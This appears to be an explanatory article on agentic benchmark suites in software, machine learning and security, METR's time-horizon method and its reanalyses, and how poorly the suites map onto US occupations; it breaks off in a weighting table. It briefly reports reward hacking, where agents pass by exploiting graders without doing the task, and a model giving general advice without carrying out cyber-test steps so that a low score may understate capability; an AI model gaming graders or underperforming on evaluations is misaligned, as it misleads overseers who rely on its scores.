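# How well agentic task suites in software, machine learning and security represent general AI capability

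## What is an agentic task suite, and what do people infer from one?

An agentic task suite is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, a code editor or a browser. Each task has instructions, a working environment and a grader. In the most cited suites, the grader is a program, often a set of unit tests, that scores the result without human judgement. Most of these suites draw their tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and forecasters use them to judge how fast AI as a whole is improving. How well the scores support such broad conclusions depends on the tasks and how they are graded.

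### One task, taken apart

Django is a widely used open-source toolkit for building websites in Python. Someone once reported that its username check accepted names ending in an invisible line break. The check compared each name with a pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break. The fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

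That bug report and its fix now form one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a change to the code. The agent never sees the tests used to judge its change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this task, such a test would submit a name with a trailing line break and check that Django rejects it. The other tests passed before the fix and should still pass afterwards, and they are included to catch changes that break something else. The agent solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

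Each attempt runs in a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system with the project and the software it needs already installed, so that every run starts from the same state. The agent works in a loop, which *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) breaks into three steps. The model reads its memory of the run so far and proposes an action, such as a command; the environment executes the command and returns the output; the output goes into memory for the next round. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allowed 50 turns. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench (2026) allows eight hours per task, a limit the strongest models rarely reach.

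The scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and runs this loop, has a large effect on the score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. In machine learning, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o won medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of data-science competitions, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. The two weaker scaffolds tended to end their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while the best one kept prompting the model to improve its entry for up to 24 hours.

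Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put this dependence into a formula. They estimate the chance that model *m* in scaffold *s* succeeds at task *j* as

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ)

where θₘ is the ability of the model, θₛ that of the scaffold, βⱼ the difficulty of the task, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two abilities add up to exactly the difficulty, the chance is one half. A benchmark result is thus a result for a pair, and also for a budget: in the experiments of Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight.

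### What the main suites contain

HCAST and RE-Bench come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 97 HCAST tasks, which take skilled people between one minute and 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench tasks, which are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The tasks include fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate.

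*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks like the username example, drawn from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that engineers reviewed by hand. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, including private code bought from startups, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 still longer tasks, on which an average attempt uses 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

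Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. MLE-bench has 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the most accurate predictive model. It ranks the agent's entry against the original human leaderboard.

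In security, *Cybench* has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, puzzles from hacking competitions in which the solver must find a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system and recover a secret string. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and almost 25 hours per task. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent reads a description of a flaw and writes an input to trigger it, and the grader runs that input on versions of the program from before and after the flaw was repaired. The input counts only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), also covers finding and repairing flaws.

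Scores on a suite can climb quickly. The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, whereas R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on the Verified subset. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. Designers then build harder suites. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 33.8% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose organisers had set out to collect tasks that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time. A score therefore depends partly on how hard the designers chose to make the suite, and comparing models or dates on the same suite is more informative than the percentage alone.

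### Why these three fields

Ease of grading explains much of the concentration in software, machine learning and security. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding because a benchmark needs tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, and code can be checked by running unit tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) adds that these tests are reusable, run quickly and need no human reviewer. In these fields, the means of grading also often exist before anyone builds a suite. Open-source developers write tests for their own repairs, so Jimenez and colleagues could start from about 90,000 proposed code changes and keep those that came with a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Kaggle keeps the leaderboards from its machine learning competitions. CyberGym draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has run open-source programs on random inputs since 2016 and recorded which inputs exposed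 flaws.

The work also happens entirely on a computer, so it can all run inside a container. Developers and governments have reason to watch these skills, because an AI that does machine learning engineering could speed up AI development itself, and one that finds exploitable flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Chan and colleagues offer MLE-bench as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the policies in which those companies tie precautions to what their models can do.

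Task suites are covering a wider range of subjects. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, agents hand in files that include chip designs, music scores and business decisions. But the requirements for tasks have stayed the same. The Terminal-Bench call for contributions invited any realistic, valuable and challenging computer task, provided that an agent could do it from the command line and a program could verify the result.

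### Four claims and the evidence each one needs

People who design tests for humans have names for the ways a score can fail to support a conclusion. Suppose a learner passes a driving test on a dry morning in the streets around the test centre. Construct validity is whether the test measured the ability to drive rather than something else that also earns a pass, such as having memorised the route. External validity is whether the result holds in other conditions, such as on a motorway, at night or in a van. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts an outcome outside the test, such as whether people who score well go on to have fewer accidents. Finding that out requires following them for some years.

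*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), following the classic measurement literature, defines reliability as agreement under the same conditions. Two driving examiners may agree on every candidate even if they grade only parking, so reliability doesn't show that a test measures driving ability as a whole.

AI benchmarks are often published without evidence of their validity. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues. More than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half offered neither argument nor data for their validity. This can lead to odd results. In experiments for *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers changed the data behind a question so that they supported a different answer, but the benchmark's answer key stayed the same. An agent that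 ignored the new data still got full marks, while one that followed them scored zero.

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that people make on the strength of the same percentage:

1. The agent solves the tasks in the suite.
2. It solves other tasks of the same kind.
3. It does real jobs in the same field.
4. It is capable in general.

Even the first of these claims requires more evidence than the score. When OpenAI gave Gemini 3 Flash only the identification number of the username task, the model returned the text of the report and the corrected pattern, down to the line numbers. An agent that has memorised this much can pass the hidden tests without diagnosing anything. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure during training, and it stopped reporting the score. Contamination varies from suite to suite. Wang and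 colleagues compared older and newer flaws in CyberGym and found no strong effect. Supporting the claim therefore requires a check for memorised answers and a grader that accepts correct work and rejects faulty work.

One way to check whether a score carries over to similar tasks is to test the same models on a new set built the same way. Deng and colleagues built such a set for SWE-bench Pro from startups' private code. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, while GPT-5 resolved 41.8% and 15.7%. Newer models have long since passed these scores, but the gap is large. The models may have benefited from familiarity with public code, or the startups' code may be harder to work in, and this comparison can't show which.

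Claims about how well agents would do real jobs need evidence from real work. Brand and Denain estimate that experienced engineers could finish around 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in under an hour, and most are bug fixes with a clear description. They conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects unaided, which would leave people free for system design and new features. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an agent able to do eight-hour tasks in its suite cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, because the suite's tasks assume no background knowledge of the project and have success criteria that a program can score. Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects and found 25 previously unknown flaws, which is direct evidence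 about real security work that a suite score could not provide.

The broadest inference people draw from task suites is about general capability. Xiaomi draws it in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models. During reinforcement learning, in which training rewards successful attempts, the larger model's score on a coding suite rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the models also improved on general workflows, visual tasks and security. Xiaomi interprets the pattern as a sign of "more general agentic intelligence". Gains in four areas are better evidence of this than a gain in one, but Xiaomi had trained the models on tasks from all four. Improvement in an untrained area would have been stronger evidence.

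Skill on one suite does not always carry over to another, even a closely related one. Models tuned specifically for software repair scored at most 2.0% on CyberGym, while the general-purpose Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9%. Broadly trained models may well transfer better than specialised ones, but this needs to be measured. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites Raji and colleagues, who call it "dangerous and deceptive" to present any benchmark as general-purpose, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who remark that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

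### Who relies on the inference

Forecasters have to assume at least that suite results carry over to real jobs. Kwa and colleagues predict from their trend that, within five years, AI systems will automate many software tasks that now take people a month, provided their results generalise to real software work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, tracks SWE-bench Pro on a public dashboard to monitor capabilities and ground discussions of safety, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Governments use the suites too. The British government's open-source evaluation library includes Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, ready to run on any model.

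AI laboratories also use the scores to inform decisions about release. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly because the benchmark was relevant to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks. In these decisions, laboratories often infer from a low or unremarkable score that a model poses no new danger. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, compares a coding model with its peers on Cybench, with ten attempts per task, and finds it level with Qwen3-Coder and below gpt-oss-120b. This inference assumes that a model that fails the suite would also fail at the harmful activity, but a model can fail for reasons other than lack of skill. In the same tests, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on a challenge without carrying out the steps, and an automatic grader scores that response zero, just as it would a genuine attempt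 that failed.

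## How does a suite become a time horizon?

Percentages from different suites are hard to compare, so METR's time horizon expresses a model's results as a length of human working time. Kwa and colleagues set out the method in 2025 and plotted each model's horizon against its release date. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit this chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

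### Timing people and running agents

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original paper they made about 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks were too hard for the oldest models, so Kwa and colleagues added 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at these short tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones.

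A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note for METR, the paper's first author, Thomas Kwa, estimates that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% greater. METR leaves out failed attempts because, in Kwa's view, people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Where METR has no usable timing, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

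Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the study by Kwa and colleagues and six in METR's current description. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, an agent must match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the grader without doing the task, and rescore those runs.

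The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success on it. For each agent, METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's actual results most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor.

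Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

METR's curve has the same shape as the one Ge and colleagues use, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so its results come out in minutes and hours. Ge and colleagues use item-response theory, which infers difficulty from the agents' own successes and failures, as designers of school tests do with pupils' answers. METR's method assumes that tasks get harder for agents in step with the logarithm of the time they take people. This assumption held fairly well in the original data, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

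### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, one fifth as long. This ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so when *t* is 24 minutes, *b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal ln 4, or 1.39. Because *h* is five times *t*, the difference between the logarithms is log₂ 5, or 2.32. The slope *b* is therefore 1.39 divided by 2.32, or about 0.6.

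A 16-hour task is three doublings longer than the two-hour horizon. The exponential is exp(3 × 0.6), or about 6, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. The same calculation gives the predicted chance for tasks of other lengths.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
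| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The curve is shallow. It predicts that the agent will complete about one in seven tasks that take a person two working days and fail more than a third of those that take an hour. The same formula gives a horizon of about 35 seconds at 99% reliability.

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success because its suite can't measure them reliably. Kwa estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If grader mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

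### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

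An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours will reliably complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others. The 50% is mostly an average over these two groups, not the chance of success on every task. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the suite in use at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

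Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome. They calculate that the figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. An agent that has failed a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another run than a 50% success rate suggests. Extra runs on the same tasks also add little information about a model, so the precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number and variety of tasks.

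Even a correctly interpreted time horizon isn't enough to determine which jobs a company can hand over to an agent. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon may not double the amount of work automated, because an agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people new to a project, who are slower than insiders. It applies only to software, machine learning and security, since horizons in other fields can be many times longer or shorter.

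### Where the suite runs out

Early in 2026, METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. It computes the interval by randomly resampling the suite many times, so that some task families, tasks and runs appear more than once and others drop out, and refitting the curve each time. The interval therefore mostly reflects how much the horizon would change with a different set of similar tasks. The intervals became narrower with the larger suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

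The same models also got different time horizons on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of these shifts to the changed tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new software for running the tests.

Within months, the best models were close to the top of the new suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Locating the task length at which success falls to one half requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it. The suite has few tasks longer than 12 hours and none longer than 30, so the results constrain the lower end of the interval much better than the upper end.

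In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Time Horizon 1.1 can show that most of its tasks are too easy for a model at that level, but not by how much. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

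### How much the analysis matters

When a model fails few of the tasks, its horizon depends more heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Alexander Barry examined assumptions about that shape in a note that METR published in March 2026. Shortly before, METR had corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

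Barry's most surprising result is that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when he changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far shorter than the horizon. Strong models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. The suite has too few very long tasks to counteract this, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same failures lower the 80% horizon, which almost doubled, to more than two hours, when Barry counted them as successes.

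Barry also tried curves that allow for occasional slips and curves that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A simple version in which all models share a single slope best predicted results on unseen task families.

A few tasks can change a model's time horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in the current suite are public. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run of one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the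 model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 is also strong at this kind of optimisation problem in general. Barry's explanation is that the suite has so few hard tasks that a handful of them can change the result a lot.

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for one task its author wrote, METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

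Errors in the human times tend to inflate the strongest models' horizons rather than cancel out, since the longest tasks on a noisy list are likely to be there partly because someone overestimated their length. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the human times, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a suite with no noise. With METR's usual curve, the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% on average. He considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out a reduction of zero or of 60%. A cruder test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

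Most of Barry's adjustments shorten the horizons, but an adjustment for failed human attempts lengthens them. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken that engineer more than six hours, and METR's average doesn't account for this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back into the analysis, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. In the same reanalysis, including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. It also found that if METR's timings were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

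Nguyen and Fithian questioned how METR converts human time to difficulty. METR's formula assumes a straight line, in which each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that they allowed to bend but never fall. In one version of the analysis, they also estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results. On these 228 tasks, difficulty rises almost in a straight line, except that it barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an agent than a three-minute one.

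Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal progress. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mainly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and makes little difference to the strongest models. It moves some of the GPT-4-era estimates outside METR's published intervals. On tasks held back from the fitting, the spline models beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, though for most individual models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

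### The trend and the level

These reanalyses change the trend much less than they change individual horizons. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, including those that changed horizons by a factor of two or more.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, so the whole line moves up on a logarithmic chart and its slope stays the same. The wide range of the data also limits how much an error in one horizon affects the measured growth. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, which is roughly 14 doublings. If the figure for Opus 4.6 is wrong by a factor of two, the count is 13 or 15.

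Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to trust the trend. Their item-response analysis assigns each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale, so a reader can doubt the hours on the chart's vertical axis and still accept the rise. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they assume that the tasks represent real software work, which the statistics can't establish.

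Errors that grow with task length would be more serious, because they would distort the estimated growth rate. METR timed people on few of its long tasks, and Kwa reports a colleague's concern that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have had its stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Those tasks would then look too short, and growth would look slower than it was. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on their own suite over a similar period. They suspect that the time labels on SWE-bench Verified, which assume someone who knows the code, are least accurate for the easiest tasks.

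Doubling times over short periods are less reliable for the same reason. With Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The claim that horizons have grown exponentially for years is therefore well supported, but estimates of how much growth has recently sped up depend on which tasks are in the suite.

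Anyone deciding whether to give an agent a day's work needs to know the agent's time horizon, and the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than one working day to more than eight. That uncertainty matters less to forecasters, because at the doubling times above, an error of a factor of two moves a predicted date by only three to seven months. Forecasters have more difficulty choosing a trend curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

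## How much of human work do the suites cover?

METR's time horizons describe tasks in software, machine learning and security, but most people do other kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure this mismatch. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (a different group from the CyberGym team), matched 72,342 tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to occupations in the US labour market. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro, MLE-bench and Terminal-Bench, as well as suites for web browsing, office software and science, and two that involve physical work.

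### Matching tasks to jobs

The match relies on O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. According to O*NET OnLine's *O*NET Overview*, the database lists 1,016 occupations and more than 19,000 statements of what people do in them. One statement for accountants is that they prepare adjusting journal entries. O*NET groups these statements, through two intermediate levels, into 41 general work activities such as "Getting Information".

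Wang and colleagues arranged this material into two trees. One divides work by field, from 23 job families down to occupations and then tasks. The other divides it by activity, from four broad categories (information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others) down to the 41 general activities, which the study calls skills. The study used GPT-5 to identify, from each benchmark task's instructions, every branch of the two trees that the task involved. For instance, a request to check how a company had categorised its expenses belongs under both finance and office support.

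Many benchmarks contain thousands of near-identical tasks, so the researchers labelled large ones in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost no new branches. This left 10,288 examples.

People then checked a sample of GPT-5's labels. The paper's main text describes two annotators and 90 examples, while an appendix describes three graduate students and 20 examples from each benchmark. Both report around 90% agreement with GPT-5. The true error rate may be higher than this suggests, because the annotators saw GPT-5's labels first, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. Some tasks also have no single right label. For example, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

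### Where the tasks fall

Computing has the largest share of the examples, about 45%, while office work has about 17%. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, lists 8,622 examples for computer and mathematical occupations and 3,186 for office and administrative support. The study's total of 19,179 apparently counts an example once in each field it touches.

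Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of US employment, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) puts it at 3.4%. The 7.6% is probably a share of only part of the workforce, because the study's 5.2 million computing workers are 7.6% of about 68 million people but 3.4% of about 153 million. On either figure, the benchmarks give computing several times its share of jobs.

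Some of the neglected fields would be well within an agent's reach, since people do most of the work on a computer. The study estimates that management is 88% digital, yet it accounts for 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. The shortfall is largest in management, which has 7.2% of US jobs. Law has only 0.8% of jobs, so a representative suite would contain few legal tasks too. (The DeepLearning.AI summary gives 676 management examples, which would be 3.5% of the total rather than 1.4%, but that is still about half of management's share of jobs.)

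The benchmarks cover activities just as unevenly, and two of the 41, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", dominate. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, citing the study's charts, reports that "Working with Computers" has 6,840 examples, while guiding subordinates and developing teams have none.

Wang and colleagues add that the two dominant activities account for less than 5% of US employment, although the separate figures they give, 3.1% and 2.4%, sum to 5.5%. They weighted each occupation's employment by how important O*NET rates each activity in it, then divided the total among all 41 activities. The result is therefore not the share of workers who use a computer or look things up, and any two activities would get 4.9% if all were equally important. The evidence that the suites cover work unevenly is instead that they have thousands of examples for one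 activity and none for others.

### Touching a job is not representing it

The study defines coverage as the share of a tree's branches that a suite's tasks reach. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the tree of fields and 85.4% of the tree of activities.

These figures overstate how much work the suites cover. The coverage percentages for fields are all multiples of 1/23 (56.5% is 13/23), which suggests that the calculation counted whole job families. If so, a single task is enough to cover a family that may contain dozens of occupations. SWE-bench, which consists entirely of repairs to Python projects, covers three of the 23 families and seven of the 41 activities. Even GDPval, a set of professional assignments with the widest coverage of any suite in the study, covers only 11 families.

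A second mapping shows that a benchmark can be matched to an activity while testing little of it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks, most of them not for agents, to the same 41 activities, and 24 of the activities received at least one. The 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Only two benchmarks are listed under "Developing Objectives and Strategies", and one of them is the bar exam.

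A stricter measure is the share of each occupation's activities that a benchmark covers. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) applies this measure to a benchmark built from business cases, and finds that the questions cover three of the eight relevant activities of a supply chain manager and seven of the 14 of a financial analyst. The best models average more than 80% on the questions for both jobs, but those scores don't measure performance on the activities that the questions leave out.

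Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction between relevance and representativeness. They also tried to measure how simple the tasks are, and found that 27% of the examples call for only one activity. They broke recordings of agents at work into small steps and defined an agent's autonomy level as the largest number of steps at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold, such as 80%. Opening a particular page of an online dictionary takes one step, and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm takes 14. Success fell sharply as the number of steps grew, even in software. In fields other than computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps, so a good score there may only reflect easy tasks.

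Even a suite that covered every task in an occupation might not cover the whole job. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. Putka and colleagues criticise most of this research for treating a job as a list of tasks, when research on job performance has long included more than tasks.

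### Reweighting a score

Suppose that 80% of a suite's tasks are software tasks, of which an agent solves 70%, and that the other 20% come from other fields, where it solves 30%. Its score is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 30% = 62%

If the weights follow employment instead, with about 8% for computing and 92% for everything else, the same results give

0.08 × 70% + 0.92 × 30% ≈ 33%

The agent's performance on each task is the same under both sets of weights. The weights also affect how fast the agent appears to improve. If a new version solves 90% of the software tasks and does no better elsewhere, the suite score rises by 16 points and the reweighted score by 1.6. Weights matter less when an agent's scores in different fields are close together. If it solved 70% of both groups, every set of weights would give a score of 70%.

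The 33% doesn't measure how much human work the agent could do, because the 30% would then have to hold across all work outside computing, including driving, nursing and cooking. A suite's "other" tasks are far more likely to be things like filling in web forms. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that, by some measures, people could do roughly 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely, and that software tasks make up a smaller share.

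Reweighting also makes the score less precise. If the suite has 100 tasks, the 20 non-software tasks must represent 92% of employment. If the tasks are random draws from their fields, the standard error of the score roughly doubles, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. Reweighting can't make up for missing tasks, so a field with no tasks in the suite remains unrepresented.

### Which weights?

Wang and colleagues weight fields by total wages as well as by employment, which gives more weight to well-paid work. Based on the figures in the DeepLearning.AI summary, office and administrative support has 3.5 times as many workers as computing but only about 1.5 times the total wages. Management has the highest total wages of the three, at $1.3 trillion.

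Another option is to weight fields by how much people already use AI in them. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) finds that computer and mathematical work accounts for roughly 30% of Claude use, compared with 4% of US jobs. These weights suit a company that wants to know how well AI will work for its current customers, but they are a poor guide to work that AI might do in future, because people use AI most where it already works well. Management accounts for only 4% of Claude sessions, although 23% of the users who answered Anthropic's survey were managers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be using Claude for tasks other than managing.

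The table applies several of these weights to the agent in the example, which solves 70% of computing tasks and 30% of the rest.

| Source of the weights | Weight on computing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The example suite | 80% | 62% |
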